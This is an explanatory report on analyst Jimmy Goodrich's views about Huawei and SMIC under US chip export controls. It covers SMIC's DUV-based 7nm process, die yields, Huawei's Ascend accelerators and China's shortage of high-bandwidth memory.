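# Jimmy Goodrich on Huawei, SMIC and China's Advanced Chips

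## Who Jimmy Goodrich is and what the chip controls restrict

Jimmy Goodrich is an American analyst of Chinese technology who spent most of his career working for technology companies and their trade associations. The press often quotes him on how far China can get in making advanced chips while the United States and its allies withhold the best chips and chipmaking machines, a question that has occupied Washington since 2019. Two Chinese companies are central to that question. Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics company in Shenzhen, designs chips for its phones and for artificial intelligence. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), in Shanghai, manufactures chips for Huawei and others. The United States restricts both companies through export controls, which are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods and technology abroad or require a licence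 for it.

### Career and interests

Goodrich studied comparative politics and East Asian studies at Ohio University, speaks fluent Mandarin, and worked for seven years in China's technology sector. An older profile, The Conference Board's *Jimmy Goodrich*, lists his employers there as Cisco Systems, which makes network equipment; APCO Worldwide, a public affairs consultancy; and the United States Information Technology Office, which represents American technology companies in Beijing. At Cisco he was director of government affairs for greater China, according to New America's *Jimmy Goodrich*. He moved to Washington in 2012 and directed China policy at the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. In 2015 he joined the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip industry's lobby group. As its vice president for global policy, he led its work on supply chains,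 trade, export controls and China. He also helped secure the $52 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States.

It is unclear when Goodrich left SIA. *Jimmy G*, an entry on the organisation-chart site The Org, says he started at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in January 2024 and lists SIA as a past employer, so he had probably left by then. *Jimmy Goodrich*, his most recent profile, from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), lists him as a senior fellow there and a consultant to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Older biographies describe him as RAND's senior adviser for technology analysis. The IGCC profile does not list the CSIS post, though CSIS still has a page on him.

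Goodrich has spent his career in policy. For two decades he has dealt with the companies subject to the chip controls and with the Chinese officials who set industrial targets, and at SIA he directed research on Chinese industrial policy and the economics of chipmaking. He has not run a production line, so when he comments on how well SMIC's factories perform, he is presumably relying on industry contacts and on the laboratories that take chips apart, as most outside analysts do.

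Goodrich's work for SIA is also relevant when weighing his views. In a staff announcement, *Zach Isakowitz Joins SIA as Director of Government Affairs* (2023), SIA put its membership at 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue. Many members sell to China, and controls cost them sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) reported $370,000 of lobbying expenses for the first quarter of 2023, on subjects including export licences and the government's trade blacklist. Goodrich is not among the three lobbyists named in the filing, but export control policy was part of his job. In July 2023 SIA publicly asked the Biden administration to hold off on further restrictions until it had consulted the industry more fully.

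According to his IGCC profile, he now advises Western technology firms, start-ups, venture capital firms and other investors. The profile lists no clients, so readers cannot check whether a remark about Huawei affects one of them. It is also unclear whether such a client would want Huawei to look strong or weak. A chipmaker that wants to sell to China gains if people believe Huawei is catching up despite the controls, because the controls then look futile, but an investor in Huawei's Western competitors may prefer to hear that Huawei is stuck.

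In a Hoover Institution interview of 2 December 2024, the China scholar Elizabeth Economy asked Goodrich what he wished the Biden administration had done differently on China. He named the implementation of the export control rules, having told her earlier, "Your rules are only as good as the ones you enforce." Hawks hold that view, but exporters can too because it calls for no new rule, so his complaint does not show which side he favors.

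### The public record

The interview is his longest available statement on the subject, though it also covers venture capital, basic science and research ties with China. Goodrich described Huawei as the "vanguard" of a new model of Chinese industrial policy, in which a private company with commercial discipline works with state-owned enterprises such as SMIC and with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He allowed that this might turn out to be a one-off. He also argued that national totals of patents, papers and spending can support opposite conclusions, so anyone judging Chinese industries has to look at single firms, visit China and talk to factory managers and researchers. This is sensible advice, but it means his judgements rest partly on private conversations that nobody else can inspect.

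Eight weeks later he sat on a CSIS panel about Huawei, *Huawei Redux* (2025), prompted by a history of the company by Eva Dou of the Washington Post. Goodrich, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group and Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS were asked whether the restrictions on Huawei were justified. The event page has no transcript. Apart from that panel, CSIS's *James Goodrich* lists only one commentary, from February 2024, on American AI and chip companies' dealings in the Middle East, and three media appearances that year, two of them in newspaper articles about expanding chip production.

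His recent signed writing is mostly on other subjects. He wrote about nuclear fusion for IGCC in *Fusion and China's Quest for Energy Independence* (2025) and *China's Hidden Quest to Win in Pulsed Power Fusion* (2026). In a mid-2026 Wall Street Journal article, *China Presses a Weakness in America's Tech Policy*, he and David Feith of the Hudson Institute argue that Washington has worked to secure factories, lithography equipment and packaging but has barely considered instruction sets, the basic commands through which software directs a processor. The article focuses on who controls instruction sets and does not address how many chips China can make.

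Goodrich has said little on the record about Huawei's and SMIC's production. His comments are mostly a sentence or two in news stories, selected by a reporter and usually without the reasoning behind them. He may not hold the same view in 2026 that he gave in 2023.

### From design to package

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia, or Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, design chips with specialised software that comes mainly from American suppliers. Each design lays out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Most chip design companies own no factory, so they send the layout to a foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The biggest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Goodrich in the Hoover Institution interview. SMIC is China's leading foundry.

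The foundry builds the circuit in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch the pattern into the surface or deposit new material. The most capable deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, so they can print much finer lines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it has never shipped one to China because the Dutch government has withheld an export licence. A foundry without EUV can still print finer lines than a single DUV exposure allows by multi-patterning, which means printing one layer in several passes. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error.

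The industry sorts manufacturing processes into nodes, with labels such as 7nm and 5nm. A smaller number means denser transistors, which generally make a chip faster or reduce its power use. The number once corresponded to a physical dimension on the chip but no longer does, so one company's 7nm process may differ from another's.

When the wafer is finished, the manufacturer cuts it into dies, the rectangular pieces of silicon that each carry one copy of the circuit. Some do not work. Yield is the share that work well enough to use, and it depends heavily on size, because a large die is more likely to contain a fatal defect. A common first approximation assumes that defects fall at random, which gives

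yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Suppose D is 0.2 per square centimetre, a figure for illustration only and not an estimate for SMIC. A die of one square centimetre, about the size of a phone processor, then has a yield of 82 percent, and a die of six square centimetres, the size of a large AI chip, has a yield of 30 percent. The wafer also holds fewer of the large dies, roughly 90 against 640. The same wafer from the same factory therefore gives about 525 good phone processors or 27 good AI chips. TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart, measured the processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, in which it found SMIC's 7nm process, at 107 square millimetres. A foundry that can supply a phone of that kind has not thereby shown that it can supply AI chips in quantity.

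An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best-known examples, and Huawei's accelerators are the Ascend series. Accelerators process data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so manufacturers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. HBM consists of stacked memory dies linked by thousands of vertical connections. Packaging joins the processor dies and memory stacks into one unit and connects that unit to the rest of the system. HBM comes from memory companies rather than the foundry. Three of them, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, have made nearly all of it.

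Analysts measure a factory's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process each month. Multiplying a country's wafer starts by the number of dies per wafer and by the yield gives its number of good dies. Dividing that by the number of dies in each accelerator gives the number of accelerators it can make, provided it has enough HBM and packaging capacity to finish them. Compute, the computing power available for AI, is the number of accelerators times the performance of each one. The American controls have affected almost all of these quantities.

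### The controls from 2019 to 2024

The Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, which meant suppliers needed a licence to send it anything covered by US export rules. The Justice Department had indicted Huawei that January for theft of trade secrets, wire fraud conspiracy and obstruction of justice, according to a speech on the USC U.S.-China Institute's site by an American official whose bureau nominated the company for the list. The listing denied Huawei American components, software and technology. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) repeats Huawei's claim that it had replaced more than 13,000 components by 2023. The rules covered foreign-made products only if enough of their value was American. TSMC's chips generally fell below that threshold, so TSMC kept making Huawei's processors.

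A May 2020 rule closed that route by extending US jurisdiction to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software. Every advanced foundry used American equipment. In August the department widened the rule to cover chips that other companies had designed, so that Huawei could not buy them ready-made. The two steps cut Huawei off from TSMC, which stopped deliveries that September, and left it needing a Chinese foundry.

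In December 2020 the department also put SMIC on the Entity List, denying it equipment "uniquely required" for making chips at 10nm and below. That wording left out a lot of equipment, since few machines are used only for advanced nodes. With multi-patterning, a DUV machine bought for an older process can also print the layers of a 7nm chip, and SMIC was making a 7nm chip for Huawei by 2023.

Before October 2022, the US government had mostly targeted companies one at a time. The rules it issued that month applied to China as a whole. They denied Chinese buyers the most powerful AI accelerators and denied Chinese factories the American tools, parts and staff needed for advanced production, which for processors meant roughly 16nm and below. An accelerator was restricted if it exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded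 with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading products with slower connections, which it could legally sell in China.

The October 2023 rules denied China those versions too. The Commerce Department stopped testing connection speed and judged chips by total processing performance and by performance relative to die area, so that suppliers could not avoid the controls by splitting one large chip into several small ones. It also added more equipment to the controls, including some DUV machines, and required licences for accelerator sales to several dozen other countries from which chips might be re-exported to China.

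On 2 December 2024 the department barred American and foreign manufacturers from selling China high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Huawei needed for its Ascend accelerators. It also restricted two dozen more kinds of chipmaking equipment and added 140 names to the Entity List.

Goodrich recorded his Hoover Institution interview on the same day, but in it he discussed the October 2022 package. He thought it was too early to say whether that package would work. He argued that two years was less than a full technology cycle, since a new chip takes two or three years to design, and that China had meanwhile built up stockpiles, smuggled in chips and obtained some access to TSMC. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

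In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, then reversed the decision in July. In *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, Tang (2026) reported new restrictions in November 2026 on Chinese use of American chips in data centres outside China.

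## How SMIC made a 7nm chip, and how many it can make

Goodrich gave his fullest account of Chinese chipmaking in *China’s Evolving Semiconductor Strategy* (Goodrich, 2024), published on IGCC's blog on 29 May 2024, the day after China announced a third state chip fund, worth $47.5 billion. He put China "two or three generations" behind Taiwan, South Korea and the United States in the most advanced processors, because it could not buy the best production equipment. He thought Chinese engineers might be able to make 5nm chips with their existing lithography machines, and said Huawei was leading the effort. But he expected them to have trouble making enough chips for China's AI companies.

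By then Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, with its Chinese-made 7nm processor, had been on sale for nine months. Goodrich does not mention the phone in the essay or in his Hoover Institution interview that December, and none of the media appearances CSIS lists for him is about it. He may have discussed it on the CSIS panel about Huawei. But the essay's claims about SMIC are specific enough to test, and the phone is the best evidence to start with.

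### What the teardowns found

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro in late August 2023 but did not publish how powerful its processor was. TechInsights took one of the phones apart in its Ottawa laboratory and shared its report with the press on 4 September, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). It found a Kirin 9000s, designed by HiSilicon, and concluded from identifying features on the die that SMIC had made it. The engineers then measured the spacing of the transistor gates, the fins (the upright slivers of silicon that form the transistors) and the lowest metal wires. The features were finer than in SMIC's 14nm process but coarser than in a 5nm process, so the team classed the chip as 7nm.

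The die measured 107 square millimetres, 2 percent larger than that of the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei on its 5nm process until 2020. A 7nm process fits fewer transistors into the same area, so Huawei's designers had fewer to work with than three years earlier.

SMIC stopped using nanometre labels after 14nm and calls its later processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. The Kirin 9000s was made with N+2, which TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* describes as the company's second 7nm generation. In July 2022, TechInsights had found a chip made with the first, N+1, in the MinerVa7, a Bitcoin mining machine. Jason Abt pointed out in *SMIC's Next Generation Process* that this was already a big jump, since SMIC's most advanced known process until then was 14nm. A mining chip is an easier first product because it repeats one small calculating circuit many times and needs little memory.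 A phone processor combines several kinds of circuit with fast on-chip memory, and the chip is useless if any essential part fails.

SMIC's progress was therefore visible more than a year before the phone went on sale. CSIS still called the phone chip a "legitimate breakthrough" because China had kept advancing despite controls meant to hold Huawei and SMIC at about 10nm. The chip was well short of the best made elsewhere.

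### How DUV machines print 7nm features

Dick James's analysis for TechInsights, *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, points out that TSMC and Intel had both made 7nm products using only DUV machines. He was correcting many politicians and journalists, who had assumed that nobody could make a 7nm chip without EUV.

The difficulty is one of optics. The closest spacing of lines that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure is

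spacing = 2 × k × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines put a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With light of 193 nanometres, the theoretical limit is then about 72 nanometres, and factories manage something nearer 80. The finest lines in a 7nm process are only 30 to 40 nanometres apart.

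One way round this is to split a layer's pattern between two masks, the stencils through which the machine shines light. The factory prints and etches the first half of the lines, coats the wafer again, and prints the second half in the gaps. If the second exposure is off by more than a few nanometres, neighbouring wires come too close or touch.

A different method avoids that alignment. Engineers print lines 80 nanometres apart and cover them with a thin film. They etch the film off the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the two sides of each line, and then dissolve the lines. Each line leaves two thin walls, which are 40 nanometres apart if the engineers have chosen the dimensions correctly. The walls serve as the mask for etching the layer below. Repeating the sequence halves the spacing again. But the method produces only parallel stripes, which the factory must cut in the right places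 to make a circuit. This takes more exposures, which also have to be aligned.

An EUV machine can print many of these layers in one pass. DUV needs extra passes, each with more coating, exposing, etching and cleaning, so the same machines finish fewer wafers a month. Each extra pass also adds defects. Suppose, for illustration, that DUV needs 30 more passes and each adds 0.002 fatal defects per square centimetre. The total of 0.06 defects per square centimetre would reduce a phone processor's yield by about 6 percent and that of a 665-square-millimetre die by a third.

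These drawbacks make more advanced chips harder to produce, but not impossible. James thought multi-patterning could take SMIC to 5nm and potentially 3nm, with lower yields and higher costs that the Chinese state might choose to ignore. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Cannot Halt China's Semiconductor Advance to 5nm* reports that Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice president, also believed SMIC could reach 5nm with ASML machines it already owned. Goodrich's remark about stretching old machines to 5nm agreed with what lithography specialists thought.

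### From a phone chip to an AI chip

The yield formula introduced earlier gives these results for three sizes of die.

| Fatal defects per cm² (illustrative) | 107 mm² die | 400 mm² die | 665 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 45% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 14% | 4% |

The smallest die is the Kirin 9000s. The other two are about the size of the processor dies in Huawei's recent AI accelerators. Huawei has shrunk those dies from 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably to improve yield, according to Epoch AI, a research group. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, one wafer gives about 480 good phone processors, 64 dies of the middle size or 21 of the largest.

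At 0.5 defects per square centimeter, more than half of SMIC's phone processors would work, enough for a decent phone business, but it would have to throw away 96 of every 100 large AI dies. At 0.1, it could make both phone processors and large AI dies. The Mate 60 Pro's release was consistent with either defect rate.

The formula somewhat underestimates the yield of large dies, because defects tend to cluster and leave more dies untouched. An AI chip also contains many identical cores, so the manufacturer can often disable a faulty one and sell the chip with the rest. *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls* (Zhang and Schneider, 2023) raised the possibility that going from phone chips to AI accelerators would be easier than policymakers thought. It was a September 2023 discussion with two chip analysts, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis and Doug O'Laughlin of Fabricated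 Knowledge.

### Disagreement over yield and volume

Nobody can determine SMIC's yield by examining phones, because the phones contain only chips that passed testing. Estimates have to come from people with knowledge of the factory or from reasoning about its equipment, and they differed from the start.

SemiAnalysis gave the most favorable assessment, judging on 12 September 2023 that N+2 was a true 7nm process in density, with good yields. The Japan Times (2023) reported SemiAnalysis's finding that SMIC had apparently used some of the same tools that TSMC used for its own 7nm process, which makes a respectable yield plausible. The newspaper also cited experts who saw technical limits, especially in raising output. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* expressed doubt that SMIC could make the chip profitably in volume with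 DUV, and suggested that the new phone might be a small fraction of Huawei's shipments.

US Commerce Department officials doubted both the yield and the volume. In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told CBS News that the chip was "years behind" American ones and that this showed the controls were working, according to Manners (2024), *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*. Raimondo was defending her own department's policy, and her remark was about quality, on which there was little dispute. SemiAnalysis could accept that SMIC was years behind and still expect it to make a great many chips.

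Little information about yield has emerged since, and most of it is unfavourable to SMIC. American Affairs says yields are often low and inconsistent because SMIC is pushing DUV machines beyond their intended use. World Trade Scanner's *US Restrictions on China Inhibit Advanced Chip Production*, a news article from February 2026, cites experts and industry insiders who say that SMIC has struggled to make enough chips, and that its chips are prone to defects and use more electricity than the best foreign ones. SMIC did not respond to the reporter.

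Actual numbers are even rarer. Xataka On's *China Is Close to Manufacturing 5 nm Chips* reports a claim by a Dr Kim, formerly of Samsung, that SMIC's 5nm yield is below 30 percent. The claim is second-hand and hard to interpret without knowing the die size. A 30 percent yield implies about 1.1 fatal defects per square centimetre for a phone processor like the Kirin 9000s, which is very poor, but 0.18 for a 665 square millimetre die, which would be quite good.

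SemiAnalysis, which again has the most detailed public estimate, puts SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calls these figures conservative and adds that Huawei is building its own factories, not all of which are under export controls. It also estimates that Huawei's accelerators need at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month. On those figures, SMIC should have plenty left over for phones and other customers.

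Those customers do not seem to be finding it. In July 2026 Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, described SMIC's limited 7nm-class capacity as a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips. Huawei may get priority for the wafers, or SMIC's yields may be lower than SemiAnalysis assumes, in which case every customer needs more wafers for the same number of working chips. The second explanation fits the reports of defects, but both could be true, and the capacity estimate may simply be too high. In May 2026 TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) still treated a doubling of SMIC's wafer output as a possibility.

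SMIC's accounts are of limited help in estimating its 7nm output. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (Luke James, August 2026) reports that the company used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the previous quarter, nearly tripled its profit to $479 million and told customers to expect higher prices. SMIC is plainly not short of orders, but the utilisation figure covers the whole company, including its large business in older chips, so we can't tell from it how many 7nm wafers SMIC processes or how many dies on them work.

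Goodrich is closer to SemiAnalysis on technology, since he took a Chinese 5nm process seriously, and closer to the Commerce Department on volume. His forecast of a shortage has held up for two years, but it was fairly safe, because Chinese demand for AI chips was growing so fast that SMIC could expand quickly and still fall short. He gave no figure for output, so it is unclear how large a shortage he expected.

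### N+3 and the supply of machines

SMIC's newest known process, N+3, is often described as 5nm-class. Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, maintains that Chinese processors now perform at the level of 7nm and 5nm chips, and that performance matters more than the label, according to ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026). TechInsights' newsletter *The Chip Insider* instead classes N+3 as a third generation of 7nm. N+3 was found to pack transistors more densely than N6, TSMC's refined version of its 7nm process, but the newsletter dismisses the idea that this was a breakthrough. TechInsights had put SMIC four years behind in 2023, and the newsletter put the gap at six years because TSMC had improved faster than SMIC.

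ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), published three months after Goodrich's essay, put the gap between SMIC and TSMC at about five years. A new generation arrives every two or three years, so his "two or three generations" could mean four to nine years, which is consistent with all of these estimates. His prediction that China would probably fall further behind in some areas even as it advanced was easier to prove wrong. If TechInsights' dating is right, that has happened in processors. The 5nm chip he expected has arrived by Xie's standard but not by TechInsights'.

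Goodrich also wrote that China still relied on the imported machines it had already installed. War on the Rocks explains that SMIC had acquired its DUV machines without breaking American rules. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, but Japan's rules didn't take effect until July and the Dutch rules until January 2024, so Chinese factories had months to buy machines. Factories can keep using those machines for years, though they need spare parts and maintenance.

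American equipment was still reaching advanced Chinese chipmakers in 2026. That April the Commerce Department sent letters to three major American toolmakers, Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, to halt certain sales to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, Reuters had reported in March that Hua Hong could make 7nm chips, and the company was reportedly in line to take over some of SMIC's work on Huawei's AI chips. A second supplier would ease the shortage, but Hua Hong's 7nm production is presumably at an early stage, since Luke James still described SMIC as China's only 7nm foundry in August.

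China is also trying to build its own chipmaking machines. SiCarrier, a state-backed company founded about 2021, drew crowds at a Shenzhen trade fair in late 2025 with machines that deposit thin layers of material on wafers. NPR's *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* (2025), which reported from the fair, found that China could design and prototype relatively advanced chips but had not mastered mass production.

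Lithography machines are the hardest to replace. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had assembled a prototype EUV machine with components from older ASML systems. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025). Until a Chinese EUV machine is reliable enough for production, SMIC will have to make its most advanced chips by multi-patterning, and each finer process will take more passes.

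## Huawei's Ascend accelerators and the shortage of memory

In August 2025, a month after the Trump administration again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip in China, Goodrich argued on a talk show that the H20 was the cheapest chip in the world for inference (running a finished AI model), measured by cost per token, and that China could not yet replicate it. A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. He also complained that American export controls leak months in advance, which gives Beijing time to stockpile. These remarks come from TBPN Digest's *Export control expert Jimmy Goodrich* (2025), an unofficial summary that paraphrases him, so the wording may not be his.

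Five months earlier, CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* had quoted him as saying of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that with more compute, "God knows how capable they would be." That remark is about computing power in general, whereas his remark about the H20 is specific enough to test.

Huawei already had a chip that rated higher than the H20 on total processing performance, the US government's measure of chips. This measure multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #SMIC* gave Huawei's Ascend 910B a rating of more than 5,000 in 2024 and the H20 a rating of 2,368. Yet SemiAnalysis judged the H20 faster in practice because it had better memory.

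### Why accelerators wait for memory

To produce one token, a language model has to fetch its active parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters of one byte each. The H20's memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes a second (TB/s), so fetching them takes 25 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about two operations per parameter, so a chip capable of a quadrillion operations a second finishes it in 0.2 milliseconds and is idle for the rest of the time.

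Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so that the users share each reading of the parameters. The problem is also smaller in prefill, when the model processes the user's prompt, because it can work on many tokens together. It is worst in decode, when the model writes its answer one token at a time.

HBM, the stacked memory beside the processor, shortens the processor's wait for data by widening the connection between them. The manufacturer makes dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, etches tiny holes through them and fills the holes with metal. It then stacks the dies on a base die that routes signals in and out. Early versions had four DRAM dies in a stack, and stacks now have up to sixteen. An interposer, usually a slab of silicon with very dense wiring, connects the stack to the processor. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) puts HBM at half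 the production cost of an AI chip.

Stacking is hard because one bad die or bond can ruin the whole stack. If each of eight layers has a 98 percent chance of surviving, 85 percent of the stacks work. If each has a 90 percent chance, only 43 percent work.

### From the 910B to the 950

Huawei introduced the first Ascend 910 in 2019. In 2022 it introduced the 910B, which it designed for SMIC to make. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology attributed only 75 percent of the 910B's theoretical gain in performance to better hardware. Huawei also enabled fewer cores than in the 910, probably because SMIC's yields were poor or its capacity was short. The 910B's rating works out to a little over 310 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, about a third of the speed of Nvidia's H100, which also came out in 2022.

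The 910C, Huawei's best accelerator in 2025, puts two 910B dies in one package. Epoch AI's production estimates imply that it has about four-fifths of an H100's computing power. DeepSeek reportedly tested it and got 60 percent of an H100's performance in inference.

Huawei split its next generation for 2026 into two products that use the same processor dies but different memory. The 950PR is for prefill, and the 950DT is for decode and training.

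| Chip | Production | Processor dies | Peak arithmetic (quadrillion operations a second) | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 2 × 665 mm² | 0.8 at 16 bits | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 2 × 400 mm² | 2 at 4 bits | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | planned for late 2026 | 2 × 400 mm² | 2 at 4 bits | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2, near the 850 mm² limit | 13.5 at 4 bits | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |

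Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so their speeds are comparable only at the same number of bits. At 4 bits, the B300 is nearly seven times as fast as either 950. At 8 bits, the 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which was four years old by then.

The 950DT matches the H20's bandwidth and has more than three times its arithmetic throughput, so Huawei can now design a chip with better specifications than the H20. But at the price of about $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes, the 950DT provides only 0.2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per dollar. The H20 provided 0.33 at the average price of $12,000 that TechPowerUp reported in 2024. If bandwidth limits inference, Goodrich's claim about cost per token still holds, though this depends on Epoch AI's guess at the 950DT's price.

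Huawei's software widens the gap. CSIS cites a 2024 Financial Times report that even Huawei's staff found the company's AI software "difficult and unstable to use". DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, despite help from Huawei's engineers. Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

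Huawei first announced the 950 and its successors in September 2025 (Gordon, *Huawei reveals plans for new Ascend AI chips and superclusters*, 2025). A year later it said the Ascend 960DT would arrive in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is more bandwidth than the B300 has, but Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, reaches 22 TB/s.

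The 950 has smaller dies than the 910C and about two-thirds of its computing power, by Epoch AI's measure. Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve yield. CSIS's sources said in early 2025 that 20 percent of SMIC's 910B dies worked fully, or 16 of the 80 on each wafer, and they rejected a Financial Times report of 40 percent. At the same defect rate, 38 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, or about 54 per wafer. One wafer would then supply 27 of the newer accelerators instead of eight 910Cs, with roughly twice the total computing power. The actual gain may be smaller because SMIC makes the 950 on its newer N+3 process, which could have more defects.

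### The dies from TSMC

Huawei could use large dies in the 910C because TSMC had made so many of them. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7nm wafers despite the 2020 rules, through an intermediary, the Chinese chip company Sophgo. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million 910B dies for Huawei in this way. SemiAnalysis puts the number at more than 2.9 million. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports that a teardown found a TSMC die inside the 910C.

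In January 2025 the Commerce Department tried to close the route by limiting advanced production largely to approved chip designers. Sophgo's orders at TSMC fell to zero that year, according to DIGITIMES.

Because of these dies, Ascend shipments are a poor guide to what SMIC can produce. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Together they contain about 2 million dies. If a quarter of 910Cs failed in packaging, as CSIS's sources said, Huawei needed about 2.4 million. That figure lies between the two estimates of TSMC's deliveries, so those deliveries could have covered most or even all of the dies Huawei needed, although SMIC certainly made some.

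### The memory stockpile

Huawei stocked up on memory too. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that Washington planned to restrict HBM sales to China. The December rule gave suppliers until the end of the month to comply. By SemiAnalysis's count, China obtained 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung, including 7 million in December. Goodrich's complaint about leaks fits this episode closely, though he may not have had it in mind.

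A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for at most about 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got four-fifths of the memory and that a fifth of its packages fail, which reduces the total to about a million. Huawei had used most of that memory by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei entered 2026 with enough for 430,000 more 910Cs, if smuggled memory had already gone into some of the previous year's chips, and would use up the rest during the year.

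The stockpile is of no use for the 950DT. Most of it is 16 GB stacks of HBM2E, an older generation of memory, but even the smaller 96 GB version of the 950DT needs four faster stacks of 24 GB each.

### Chinese memory in late 2026

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM, has to make up most of the shortage. AI Frontiers reported in February 2026 that CXMT was still making second-generation HBM, comparable to what South Korean companies first produced in 2016. It was reportedly skipping an intermediate generation to develop HBM3, which would put it three to four years behind the leaders.

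*How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) attributes CXMT's slow progress on HBM3 mainly to process problems that the company can solve with practice. Its DRAM process is three generations old but good enough for HBM3, and Chinese toolmakers can supply machines to etch the vertical connections. CXMT has had trouble with a new gate material that makes the memory's transistors faster. It is also adopting SK Hynix's bonding method, which joins the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with resin. Thin dies tend to warp during bonding, and SK Hynix has an exclusive deal with the Japanese supplier of its resin.

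Some experts expected CXMT's HBM3 yield to stay below 40 percent until the second half of 2026. Losing about 11 percent at each layer is enough to push the yield of an eight-layer stack below that level. HBM4 would be harder to make because the best versions need a base die made on an advanced logic process, and SMIC is already struggling with such processes.

Forecasts of Chinese memory output in 2026 differed widely. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. AI Frontiers expected all Chinese makers to produce about 7 million "dies", enough for 600,000 accelerators, but those two figures are consistent only if "dies" meant stacks. Epoch AI estimated that CXMT and XMC, a smaller producer, could supply Huawei with enough memory for 240,000 950DTs, which would need about a million working stacks.

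News from the autumn supports the lower forecasts. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Chinese companies cannot make enough HBM. Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which neither company may sell to China, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. A Shenzhen broker said that the price of one unit of HBM3E, a faster version of HBM3, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The sources are anonymous, and part of the price increase may come from the worldwide memory shortage. But Huawei would be unlikely to ask customers to find foreign memory if it had enough Chinese HBM.

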